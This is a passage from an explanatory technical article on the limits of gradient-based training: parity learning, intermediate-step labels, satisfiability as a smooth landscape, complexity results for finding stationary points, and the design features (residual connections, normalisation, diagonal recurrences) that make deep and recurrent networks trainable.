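Varied inputs also help with parity. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) describes an LSTM that failed to learn parity from 100,000 random 50-bit strings but succeeded when the lengths varied between 1 and 50, presumably because the short strings were easy and what it learned from them carried over to longer ones. In their own experiments, Zhou and Riis mixed sparse and dense strings to get the same benefit, but at length 100, slightly more than 5% wrong labels was enough to interfere with learning.

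### Random targets and fixed ones

The theorem concerns a target drawn at random from a large set. If the set has only one member, there are no targets to tell apart and the bound is trivial. A known parity can be built into a network in advance, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of all the bits.

Despite the theorem, the examples do contain information about the secret subset. Each labelled string gives one linear equation about it, so Gaussian elimination works here as it does for a hash made only of XORs. For 100 bits, about 110 examples are almost always enough. But elimination needs the individual examples, not an average over them, and it fails if some labels are wrong. According to *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), the best known algorithm for noisy parities on d bits takes time 2^(O(d/log d)), which is only slightly better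 than exponential.

A tiny signal doesn't by itself prove that training fails, because a computer with unlimited precision could read the target from the last digits of the gradient. The usual proofs therefore assume that every gradient contains a small error chosen to do the most harm. Under that assumption, Takhanov's version requires about Var^(−1/3) steps. For parities with G = 1, this is about 10 billion steps at 100 bits but only about 1,000 at 30 bits, so the proven difficulty is much less than the difficulty seen in experiments. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends the argument to a finite training set, again with worst-case errors. Real rounding and sampling errors aren't chosen to hide the answer, and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent can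 learn parities with a specially built network and starting point.

Even a fixed parity is often hard for standard networks to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, and a little random noise added to every update. For any fixed parity on a large enough subset, including the parity of all the bits, the network's correlation with the target stays exponentially small unless training takes exponentially many steps. The constants are loose, and with ordinary settings the theorem applies only to subsets of roughly 1,000 bits or more. But because it covers a single target, having to find the right subset can't be the only reason full parity is hard.

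This happens because a unit with random weights is almost uncorrelated with a large parity. A weighted vote of the bits determines whether a ReLU is on or off, and Shoshani and Shamir show that the average squared correlation of such a vote with a parity of k bits is below 6e^(−k/4). For 101 bits, the typical correlation is therefore below 0.00001. If all the weights have the same size, however, the vote is a majority vote with some bits flipped. Its correlation with the full parity falls only as 1/√k and is still about 0.04 for 101 bits.

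Whether training works can depend on how the starting weights are chosen. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient descent can efficiently learn the parity of all the input bits if each starting weight is randomly +1 or −1. Adding normally distributed noise of a large enough constant size to those weights prevents this. The method works only for parities of all or nearly all the bits, so it doesn't solve the general problem of learning the parity of an unknown subset.

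### A flat landscape or a rugged one?

Some people conjecture instead that the landscape oscillates violently near weights that encode a pseudorandom function (one that no efficient test can distinguish from a random function). Gradient descent would then get stuck in local minima or wander for an exponentially long time, whatever its step size. This would be the same kind of ruggedness as in the logistic map, whereas the theorem describes a landscape that hardly depends on the target.

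For parities, the theorem limits where violent oscillations could be. The squared signals of all the targets add up to at most G², so at any given point no more than 10,000 parities can have a signal of G/100 or more. With 100 bits there are about 10^30 parities, so for a typical target, any violent oscillations that depend on the target must be confined to a tiny part of the parameter space. Both pictures could be right, with a vast, nearly uninformative region surrounding a small and very rugged one. Gradient descent would usually fail long before it reached the rugged region.

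The conjecture also can't hold for every way of setting up a model. If the pseudorandom target function h is built in and the only parameter is a multiplier w, the output is w·h(x) and the loss is a parabola with its minimum at w = 1. Any true version would have to be limited to ordinary networks that construct the function from many weights.

The closest proved results concern transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) show that if a transformer computes the parity of a long string, its parameters must lie at an isolated, very steep point in parameter space. Parity changes whenever any single bit changes, and a transformer can be this sensitive only if its parameters are finely tuned. As the string gets longer, even a tiny random change to the parameters substantially changes the outputs. In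 their experiments, the landscape around trained solutions became steeper with length for parity, but hardly changed for majority, the function that indicates whether most of the bits are ones.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, go further and prove that, for long enough inputs, the parameters that encode parity have zero volume, so a random start almost never lands on them. But the same result holds for a function that returns the first bit, which transformers learn easily at ordinary lengths, so zero volume in the limit is not enough to predict failure in practice. Both results support the idea that the solution is hard to reach, but a solution can be steep and isolated without oscillations, and parity is far too simple to be pseudorandom.

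### Labels for the intermediate steps

The most effective remedy is to give the network easier intermediate targets. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated this with images of 28 by 28 pixels, each containing a straight line that sloped up or down. The network received k images at once and had to predict whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. One part of the network turned each image into a score, and a second part combined the scores.

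When Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained the whole network on the final answer alone, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the slope of each line, the same network learned the same task within 2,500 steps for every number of images, k, that they tested. They found that with three or more images, the signal in the gradient was extremely small compared with its sampling noise, whereas an earlier study had attributed a similar failure to local minima. In an idealised version of the task, they prove that the variance of the gradient falls roughly like (k log d/d)^(k/2), where d is the number of pixels. Ignoring constant factors, this makes three images about as bad as 8 plain bits, and five about as bad as 11.

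The theorem for uncorrelated targets helps explain why intermediate labels work. If the target is the parity of a secret subset of 32 out of 64 bits, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible subsets, so the signal is at most about 7 × 10^(−10) times G. But one can also compute the parity in 31 steps, combining first pairs of bits and then pairs of earlier results. If every step has its own label, the network only has to find the right pair among a few thousand at each step, and the theorem's upper bound on the signal rises to more than 1% of G.

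Kim and Suzuki prove that this is enough for a simple one-layer transformer. During training, the transformer receives the correct results of all earlier steps (teacher forcing) and predicts the next one. With somewhat more than d² examples, a single gradient update teaches it any parity of this kind. The update works because the product of a step's label and its two correct inputs is always 1, so these products add up over the examples, while products with wrong inputs mostly cancel. However, Kim and Suzuki made the problem easier by building in a function that turns the average of two bits into their parity, so the network only had to learn which two values to combine.

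They also trained this transformer on the 64-bit task with ordinary small steps and 100,000 examples. With only the final label, the transformer stopped improving almost at once. Intermediate labels without teacher forcing improved some steps, but the final answer never got better than chance because errors in early steps spoiled the later ones. The transformer solved the task with teacher forcing, and also without it if a filter switched off each group of steps until the transformer had learned the previous group.

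*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the bits when a transformer writes down intermediate results, and a much worse one when it doesn't. Hahn and Rofin find that the steep, isolated solutions disappear if the transformer has a scratchpad. The transformer may need the written steps only during training. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the training procedure gradually replaces the steps with blank symbols, and the network learns to do the same computation internally.

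### When worked examples are rare

Language models learn from text that often gives answers without the reasoning behind them. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* by training transformers to predict the next symbol in examples of the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples listed the running parity after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. After more than 12 million examples, the models still did no better than chance when they always chose the most likely symbol.

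The models had learned the long method, although their most likely response was a short guess. When they sampled symbols from their own probabilities, they wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and were right when they did. They guessed the rest of the time, so their overall accuracy was 62.5%.

In the experiments, the models preferred the long method only when it made up at least about a third of the examples, and a short calculation shows why. Let q be the share of long examples. A long response always begins with the first bit, while a short one matches the first bit half the time by chance. When the first symbol matches the first bit, the odds of continuing rather than stopping are q to (1 − q)/2, so continuing is more likely only if q is above 1/3.

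Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and accuracy quickly rose to 100%. In the simplest version, the model trains only on its own correct responses. This keeps all the long responses but only half the short ones, so the odds of a long response double in each round. If a quarter of responses are long at the start, one round is enough to pass the threshold. If only 1% are long, it takes six. Reinforcement learning only had to make the model use a method it had already learned from the worked examples, so it didn't have to find the secret of parity in an almost constant gradient. When the researchers switched too early, the model sometimes failed to learn the task.

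Labels for the steps are not always enough, however. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of a sequence of rearrangements of five objects. Even with the correct running result as a label at every position, models that had to answer without writing down steps failed on long sequences, with two-layer models failing at 16 rearrangements and four-layer models at 64. This is because a single pass through a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps. Models that wrote down each result were right at every length tested, up to 128. On a related task that does have a shallow solution, the models without written steps reached only 25% accuracy at length 128, because training didn't find that solution.

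## Could a better gradient method optimise every differentiable function?

No future optimiser will be able to find the lowest point of every differentiable function if it can only measure values and slopes at points of its choice. For example, a function on a cube with one dimension per parameter and sides of length 1 might equal 1 everywhere except for a smooth dip to 0 around one hidden corner. If the dip has a radius of 1/2, each measurement can test at most one corner. With 100 parameters there are about 10^30 corners, so finding the right one takes about 6 × 10^29 measurements on average.

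A better method could also read the program that computes the function, which might reveal the corner immediately. Even this probably isn't enough in general, and turning logic problems into smooth functions helps show why.

### A formula as a landscape

Consider the logical formula

(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b),

which holds when exactly one of a and b is true. Each bracket is a clause, and the satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true.

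Now let a and b be real numbers, with 1 for true and 0 for false, as in the relaxed hash functions. A clause fails only if all its parts are false. The product (1 − a)(1 − b) is therefore 1 if the first clause fails and 0 if it holds, and ab does the same for the second. Squaring these products and adding a penalty for values other than 0 and 1 gives

F(a, b) = [(1 − a)(1 − b)]² + [ab]² + [a(1 − a)]² + [b(1 − b)]².

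F is a polynomial, so it is differentiable everywhere. It is also a sum of squares, so it is zero only if every term is zero. The last two terms are zero only when a and b are each 0 or 1, and for those values the first two are zero only when both clauses hold. The minimum is therefore 0, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two solutions of the formula.

Adding the clauses (NOT a OR b) and (a OR NOT b), which together require a and b to be equal, makes the formula contradictory. This adds the terms [a(1 − b)]² and [(1 − a)b]² to F and raises its minimum to 0.375, at a = b = 1/2.

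The same recipe works for any formula. *Thinking Out of the Box* proves that the minimum of F is zero exactly when the formula can be satisfied, even if it also contains other constraints such as XORs. For a formula made of ORs, F needs only one term per clause and one per variable, so it is about as long as the formula.

### What a fast method would prove

Suppose a method could find the global minimum of every such function in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. We could then solve a formula by writing down F, running the method, rounding the result to 0s and 1s, and checking the clauses.

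The method wouldn't have to be precise, because any point where F is below 1/64 rounds to a solution. If a clause with three parts fails after rounding, each of its three factors was at least 1/2 before rounding, so its squared term, and therefore F, was at least 1/64.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A fast method for finding global minima would solve that problem too and prove that P = NP.

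Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in December 2026. An AI-written proof had recently settled a related algebraic question. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, that the proof concerns computations built from additions and multiplications, which could be much weaker than ordinary computation. So the argument rules out a fast universal method only if P ≠ NP.

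This limit applies to neural networks too. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) notes that minimising the training error is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for a network with only two hidden units, even if a network of the same shape produced the labels. It also notes that if gradient descent always found the global minimum, networks could learn every function a computer can evaluate quickly, and much of modern cryptography relies on this being impossible.

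### Where descent on a formula gets stuck

Gradient descent can get stuck even on the two-clause function. At a = b = 1/2, the slopes are zero but F is 0.25. If a and b start equal, their slopes stay equal, and small steps lead to this point. This point is a saddle, so a slight difference between a and b would eventually lead to a solution.

With the penalty multiplied by 10, F also has a true local minimum at a = b ≈ 0.10, where its value is about 0.82. Small nudges don't help gradient descent escape it, and rounding there makes both variables false, which violates the first clause.

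*Thinking Out of the Box* reports tests on random formulas with 1,000 variables, using penalties from zero to slightly more than this. A larger penalty made the optimiser less successful on formulas made of ORs or XORs, which don't need a penalty because any point where the squared terms are all zero already rounds to a solution. The penalty did help with constraints on how many variables are true, which generally need it.

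Adam, a popular optimiser for neural networks, solved random formulas with more clauses per variable than the optimisers in earlier work could. Better gradient methods can therefore help. But the test formulas had at most 3.6 clauses per variable, which is below the ratio of about 4.27 where random formulas with three variables per clause are hardest.

### Settling for a flat point

A more modest aim is to find a stationary point, where the gradient is zero or nearly zero. Suppose the function has a lower bound and its curvature never exceeds L. By the bound in the first section, gradient descent with step size 1/L finds a gradient of length at most ε within

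2LΔ/ε²

steps, where Δ is the gap between the starting value and the lowest possible one. The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula.

*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case if the function is only guaranteed to have bounded curvature. Smoother functions leave some room for improvement. The companion paper, *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017), gives limits for deterministic methods that use only values and gradients. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2019) cites a limit for stochastic gradient descent, whose gradients are noisy because they come from samples. The step counts below ignore constant factors.

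| Type of function | Steps in the worst case | For ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded curvature | ε^(−2) | 1,000,000 |
| Curvature also changes at a bounded rate | At least ε^(−12/7) | 140,000 |
| Arbitrarily smooth | At least ε^(−8/5) | 63,000 |
| Convex with bounded curvature | ε^(−1) log(1/ε), with acceleration | 7,000 |
| Bounded curvature, stochastic gradient descent | At least ε^(−4) | 10^12 |

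None of these figures measures how good the stationary point is. On the two-clause function, gradient descent can meet the bound at the saddle without satisfying the formula. Requiring a local minimum would at least exclude saddles, but it makes the problem hard again. Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, cite earlier proofs that no polynomial-time method can always find a local minimum unless P = NP. Even checking whether a given point is a local minimum can be intractable.

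### Very precise stationary points

If a method needs 1/ε² steps to reach precision ε, each extra decimal place multiplies the number of steps by 100, so twenty decimal places take on the order of 10^40 steps. For convex functions, other methods can reach such precision efficiently. Fearnley and colleagues give strong evidence that no method can reach it efficiently for differentiable functions in general.

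The problem covers functions on a bounded region such as a square, with limits on the slope and on how fast the slope changes. The method receives programs that compute the function and its gradient, and it has to find a point where gradient descent would stop. Either the gradient is almost zero there, or the point is on the edge and going further downhill would leave the region.

Such a point is easy to recognise, and one always exists because the function has a lowest point somewhere in the region. A satisfiability problem, by contrast, may have no solution. Because of this difference, finding such a point can't be NP-hard unless another widely believed conjecture (NP ≠ co-NP) is false. Complexity theorists therefore classify problems of this kind by the reason a solution must exist, and two of their classes matter here.

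The first, PLS, covers searches that improve at each step until they can't improve further. Suppose there are 2^n positions, each with a height, and a rule that proposes a next position from each one. The task is to find a position whose proposed successor isn't lower. Such a position must exist because the heights can't fall forever, but a walk that follows the rule may visit exponentially many positions before reaching one.

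The second, PPAD, covers searches for the end of a path. There are again 2^n points, each with at most one arrow leading in and one leading out. The searcher knows one point where a path starts and must find any other point where a path starts or ends. The known path has to end somewhere, but following it may also take exponentially many steps.

The problem of finding where gradient descent stops belongs to both PLS and PPAD. It is in PLS because each small enough step lowers the function. The steps also define a continuous map from the region to itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that every such map leaves some point unmoved. Finding such a point is a PPAD problem.

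Fearnley and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS, the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS, even when the domain is a square. So a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in that class. On a line the problem is easy, because one can repeatedly halve the interval and keep a half where the function slopes downwards into it from both ends.

The proof builds a landscape on the square that encodes one PPAD problem and one PLS problem. It draws the paths of the PPAD problem as channels, with the height falling along arrows to higher-numbered points and rising along arrows to lower-numbered ones. The ends of paths become stationary points. An unavoidable stationary point also appears wherever a falling channel meets a rising one, but it doesn't solve the PPAD problem. Fearnley and colleagues hide each of these extra points in a labyrinth that encodes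 the PLS problem, so finding the point means solving that problem. They fill in the landscape between the points of a very fine grid with smooth polynomials, and check that none of the 101 kinds of grid square introduces an unintended stationary point.

If every problem in PPAD ∩ PLS were easy, then anyone given one problem from PPAD and one from PLS could always solve at least one of them quickly. That seems unlikely, and a cryptographic assumption about scrambling programs also implies that PPAD ∩ PLS contains hard problems. But nobody has proved that it does, and if P = NP, every problem in it is easy.

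The functions in the proof are artificial, but later work found the same difficulty in simpler ones. *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (2023) proves this difficulty for quadratic functions on a box with many dimensions. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) extends the result to the triplet loss, which is used to train a model to place similar items closer together than dissimilar ones.

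The theorem changes very little for ordinary training. The hardness appears only when ε is exponentially small, and Fearnley and colleagues point out that gradient descent runs in polynomial time for moderate precision, whatever the dimension. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Discover Limits of Major Research Algorithm* explains that doubling the precision may take four times as long, which is usually acceptable in machine learning. People who train networks rarely need twenty correct decimal places, and they care more about how low the loss is than about how small the gradient is.

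### A network that can learn whatever is learnable

Those results concern functions that someone else has chosen, but people who train a network can choose its design and starting weights. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon prove that if any polynomial-time algorithm can learn a family of functions from examples, then stochastic gradient descent on a suitably chosen network can learn it too, with almost the same accuracy. The network has polynomial size and trains on one example at a time. Its starting weights don't depend on which function in the family is the target, and the method still works with a small amount of noise in the updates.

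Their network is essentially a computer that uses gradient descent to write to its memory. Most of its units act as logic gates. A unit outputs 2 if its total input is above 3/2 and −2 if it is below −3/2. An AND gate adds two inputs, each −2 or 2, and subtracts 2. The total is 2 if both inputs are 2, and −2 or −6 otherwise, so the output is correct. The unit's response has zero slope at all three totals, so gradient descent never changes the gate's weights.

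The network stores each bit of memory as the sign of a weight. The gates open or close the path from that weight to the output. If the path is closed, the weight's gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change. If the path is open and the network's answer is wrong, the gradient step is exactly the right size to flip the sign.

But when the answer is right, the loss is already at its minimum and there is no gradient, so the network can't store anything. Abbe and Sandon solve this by having the network guess each label at random and output the opposite. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the gradient stores the example with its correct label. If the guess is wrong, the output is right and nothing changes. The network stores only about half the examples, but these are still a fair sample.

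To learn a parity on n bits, the network stores examples until it can write any new string as a combination of stored ones, and then combines their labels in the same way. This is Gaussian elimination in another form. It takes about 2n examples and a little over n² bits of memory. For strings of 100 bits, that is about 200 examples and 10,000 bits of memory.

### Why the batch size matters

This doesn't contradict the theorem about uninformative gradients, because that theorem concerns the average over all inputs, and the gradient from a single example still reveals that example's label. The construction fails with averaged gradients. Abbe and Sandon prove that if the updates also contain a tiny amount of random noise, and the step size and slopes aren't enormous, learning a random parity on many bits takes exponentially many steps. Some of their negative results first appeared in a 2018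 version of the paper.

Large batches don't always prevent learning, though. Abbe and colleagues show that the effect of the batch size b depends on the gradient's rounding error ρ. Changing one example in a batch changes the average by about 1/b. If bρ is below 1/8, rounding doesn't hide this change, and a suitable network can recover individual examples from the averages and run any learning algorithm on them. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², the sampling error is smaller than the rounding error, so the gradient gives only approximate averages over the whole distribution, which aren't enough to learn parities efficiently.

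With 8 bits of precision (ρ = 1/256), the positive result covers batches of fewer than 32 examples, and the negative one covers batches much larger than about 65,000 × log(n). Neither result covers batch sizes between these limits. Each extra bit of precision doubles the batch size that the positive result allows.

### The algorithm is already in the weights

The universality theorem is little help for training a network, because the programmer has to build the learning algorithm into the starting weights. For parities, a programmer who knows Gaussian elimination can just run it. There is also hardly any descent in the usual sense, because in the general construction the network guesses at random throughout the learning phase, and its error stays at about 50% until it starts using what it has learned.

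Abbe and Sandon also describe a version that doesn't require anyone to know the right algorithm. The network tries every program up to a certain length, tests them on new examples and keeps the best. But the programs can be at most log(log(n)) bits long, where n is the number of input bits. With a million input bits and logarithms to base 2, this allows programs of only four bits. Allowing programs of 100 bits would require inputs of 2^(2^100) bits.

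The basic network is also enormous, with at least 10^79 memory units. A different response curve for the units would reduce this minimum to around 1,000, so the idea does not depend on such a large network. The need for carefully constructed starting weights is a more fundamental limitation, because networks normally start from random weights, which the theorem does not cover.

If P ≠ NP, no fast method can be guaranteed to find the global minimum of every differentiable function. But particular functions can still be easy to optimise. The contradictory four-clause formula gives a landscape whose only stationary point is its global minimum, so gradient descent with small steps finds that minimum from any start. Similarly, satisfiability solvers are useful in software verification even though the general problem is NP-complete. Whether a particular network or simulator is easy to optimise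 depends on its structure, and can't be determined from these worst-case theorems alone.

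## Why can very deep networks and long recurrent computations be trained at all?

People routinely train networks with dozens of layers, and researchers have trained one with 10,000. Backpropagation multiplies one Jacobian per step, so the gradient of a long computation tends to explode or vanish unless the product of these Jacobians stays moderate in size. Networks this deep can be trained because their designers can choose operations that keep the product moderate, whereas nobody can change how a double pendulum swings.

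### Adding to the state instead of replacing it

An ordinary recurrent network computes a completely new state at each step. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, keeps the old state and adds to it. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, describe the update of each memory entry c, in simplified form, as

c(t+1) = p·c(t) + q·u(t+1),

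where u is the new input. The forget gate p and the input gate q are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. Despite the name, a forget gate of 1 keeps the whole memory.

Along this direct route, the derivative of a later memory value with respect to an earlier one is the product of the forget gates in between. If every gate equals 1, the gradient doesn't shrink at all. If every gate equals 0.999, 37% of the gradient remains after 1,000 steps. The original LSTM had no forget gate, which is equivalent to a gate fixed at 1, and on artificial tasks it learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. But the gates also depend on the network's earlier outputs, which creates indirect routes along which the gradient can still explode.

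Residual connections apply the same idea to depth. Layer k computes

x(k+1) = x(k) + F(x(k)),

so its Jacobian is the identity plus a correction, the Jacobian of F. Suppose the state is a single number and each F has a slope of 0.1. Without the added x(k), 100 layers would multiply the gradient by 10^(−100). With it, they multiply the gradient by 1.1^100, or about 14,000. If half the slopes are 0.1 and half are −0.1, the factor is about 0.6. Residual connections therefore make it hard for the gradient to vanish, but it can still explode if the corrections are large and all push the same way.

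Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual connections in 2015 after finding that a plain image classifier with 56 layers had a higher error than one with 20, even on the training images. In principle, the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and passed its result through the remaining layers unchanged. The researchers checked the gradients in the plain networks and found that their size was healthy, so vanishing gradients were probably not the cause of the higher error. With residual connections, adding layers helped, and they trained a network with 152 layers.

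Transformers add the output of every block to a running state in this way. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, puts their depth at 6 to about 100 layers. Transformers also avoid long chains of Jacobians through the text, because attention lets each position read earlier positions directly. In ordinary training on text, the model receives the real words rather than its own output, so the longest route for the gradient runs through the layers rather than through thousands of words. The drawback, as Zucchet and Orvieto note, is that computation grows with the square of the text's length.

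### Normalisation

A normalisation layer rescales values to a standard size. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, gives each unit's values mean 0 and variance 1 across a batch of examples. With it, they matched the accuracy of a leading image classifier in one-fourteenth of the training steps. Language models usually normalise across the entries of a single state instead. The simplest version, RMSNorm, divides the state by its root-mean-square size. If a layer's weights are ten times too large, the division cancels the factor of ten, both in the layer's output and in its Jacobian with respect to the input.

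Normalisation works particularly well with residual connections. Suppose that, at the start of training, each block applies random weights to its input and adds a correction as long as the input. In a space with many dimensions, a random correction is almost perpendicular to the input, so each block doubles the input's squared length. Each block also doubles the squared length of any small change to the input, so after 100 blocks the change is about 10^15 times longer.

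If we instead normalise the input to each block to length 1 but leave the running state alone, every correction has length 1, and the squared length of the state goes 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each correction is a smaller part of the state than the one before, and a small change to a large state barely affects the block's normalised input. After 100 blocks, the change has grown only about tenfold. Many current transformers use this arrangement, which Farid describes as one way to take smaller steps from layer to layer.

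Keeping the state bounded doesn't rule out chaos, though, as the logistic map shows.

### The border between order and chaos

Another way to control the product of Jacobians is to choose the right size for the random starting weights. Take a wide network without residual connections, and draw each weight with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/n, where n is the number of units per layer. Let φ be the response curve of a unit. The signal-propagation quantity that Farid gives is

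χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√Q* G)²].

Here φ′ is the slope of the response curve, Q* is the steady value that the average squared input to a unit reaches after enough layers, and G is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The formula comes from tracking a small change through one layer. Each unit multiplies the change in its input by φ′, and the random weights of the next layer multiply the average squared change by σ_w². So each layer multiplies the average squared gap between two similar inputs by χ₁, and backpropagation multiplies the average squared gradient by the same factor at each layer.

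| χ₁ | Two similar inputs | Typical gradient after 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Become indistinguishable | 0.005 times its starting size |
| 1 | Stay about as far apart | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | Separate until they look unrelated | 117 times its starting size |

A ReLU has slope 1 for about half its inputs and 0 for the rest, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2. The border is therefore at σ_w² = 2, a standard choice for ReLU networks.

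In 2016, Ben Poole and colleagues described this transition from order to chaos, and Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues showed that the depth a signal can cross grows without limit as χ₁ approaches 1, and that deep networks train only near this border. But χ₁ = 1 fixes only the average squared stretch across directions. A layer could erase half of all directions and stretch the rest by √2, and information would disappear after a few layers. Making the stretch nearly equal in every direction helps further. Farid credits this with allowing Lechao Xiao and colleagues to train 10,000-layer convolutional image networks in 2018.

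Current transformers combine carefully sized starting weights with residual connections and normalisation. But χ₁ describes only the random starting point, and training changes the weights. Farid followed this change in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published copies saved during training. Farid measured models with 70 million and 160 million parameters, using eight prompts of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

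By the end of training, the 12 layers of the larger model together stretched a small change in the most sensitive direction about a thousandfold. This figure includes any growth of the state itself. If the most sensitive directions of successive layers had lined up, the factor would have been more than 10^13. Individual layers became much more sensitive during training, but their sensitive directions also became less aligned, so the average stretch per layer for the whole network rose only from about 1.6 to about 1.8. This model is on the unstable side of the border, but with only 12 layers the growth does little harm.

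### Long memories make parameters sensitive

Even if no gradient explodes from one state to the next, training can be difficult because the same parameters act at every step. Zucchet and Orvieto show this with a recurrent unit that has just one parameter:

h(t+1) = r·h(t) + x(t+1), with r between 0 and 1.

This is an LSTM memory entry with a constant forget gate. Each step has Jacobian r < 1, so the system is stable, with Lyapunov exponent ln r. The state h is a sum of past inputs, with the input from k steps ago weighted by r^k. Changing r changes the weight of every past input that still contributes to h, so a longer memory makes h more sensitive to r.

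For independent inputs with variance 1, the average squared state is 1/(1 − r²), and the average squared slope of the state with respect to r is (1 + r²)/(1 − r²)³. The slope grows much faster than the state:

| r | Memory in steps, 1/(1 − r) | Typical state | Typical slope | Typical slope after two remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 | 500 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 22 | 16,000 | 0.71 |

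Zucchet and Orvieto call this the curse of memory. It gets worse when successive inputs are similar. With a constant input of 1, the slope at r = 0.99 is 10,000 instead of 500.

Suppose we train the unit to match another unit with r = 0.99, and the loss is half the average squared difference between their states. At r = 0.99 the curvature of the loss is about 250,000, so the step size must stay below 8 × 10^(−6) for gradient descent to converge there. If training starts at r = 0.5, where the slope is only about 3, the first update with that step size moves r by about 0.00002.

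The first remedy is to multiply the inputs by √(1 − r²), which keeps the typical state at 1 however long the memory is. The second is to train a different parameter, ν, with r = exp(−exp(ν)), so that equal steps in ν make smaller changes to r as r approaches 1. The last column of the table shows the results with both remedies, treating the input scaling as a constant during backpropagation. They help less if the inputs are strongly correlated.

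Gated networks have something similar built in, although their inventors designed them for other reasons. A forget gate is usually a sigmoid, which also changes more slowly as it approaches 1. The GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, sets its input gate to one minus its forget gate, so a unit with a long memory takes in less of each new input.

### Why diagonal recurrences help

The state of a real network has many entries. In a linear recurrence, h(t+1) = A·h(t) + x(t+1), the eigenvalues of the matrix A play the role of r. If A is diagonal, each entry of the state decays at its own rate and doesn't mix with the others. If A is a full matrix, each weight typically affects every eigenvalue, so the extreme sensitivity of the long memories spreads to all the weights.

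Zucchet and Orvieto found that the loss curved about equally sharply in the two designs, when measured along the directions of sharpest curvature. With diagonal weights, however, those directions involved only a few parameters. Adam adapts the step size of each parameter separately, so it could take small steps for those few and larger ones for the rest. With a full matrix, it had to take small steps for almost all parameters. The diagonal design is therefore still badly conditioned, but in a way that a common optimiser can handle.

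They tested this by training networks to imitate randomly chosen linear systems with ten-dimensional states. When the target had a long memory, the LRU, a diagonal model that uses both remedies, clearly beat a full linear recurrent network with ten times as many parameters. Most of the gap closed when they restricted the full network's matrix to two-by-two blocks. This restriction slightly reduces what the network can express, so the improvement must come from easier optimisation.

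Current state-space models, a family of recurrent networks that includes Mamba, use diagonal recurrences, often with gates that depend on the input. The recurrence is linear in the state, with nonlinear operations between the recurrent layers. Zucchet and Orvieto's theory assumes constant decay rates, so it doesn't strictly cover input-dependent gates. But when they tested the theory on language data at the start of training, the size of the GRUs' gradients didn't depend on the length of the memory.

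### Looped models and shortened gradients

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times, so it is both a deep network and a recurrent one. Backpropagating through every loop takes a lot of compute and memory, so many designers backpropagate only through the last few.

One argument for this assumes that the loop settles at a fixed point z, where another pass changes nothing. If J is the Jacobian of a pass and B its slopes with respect to the parameters, then

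dz/dθ = (I + J + J² + J³ + ⋯)B.

Backpropagating through k passes keeps the first k terms, and the one-step gradient keeps only the first, I. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves that if J shrinks every vector by at least some fixed factor, the error falls exponentially with k, at a rate that depends on that factor. If J is a single number, the one-step gradient is half the true gradient for J = 0.5 but only a tenth of it for J = 0.9.

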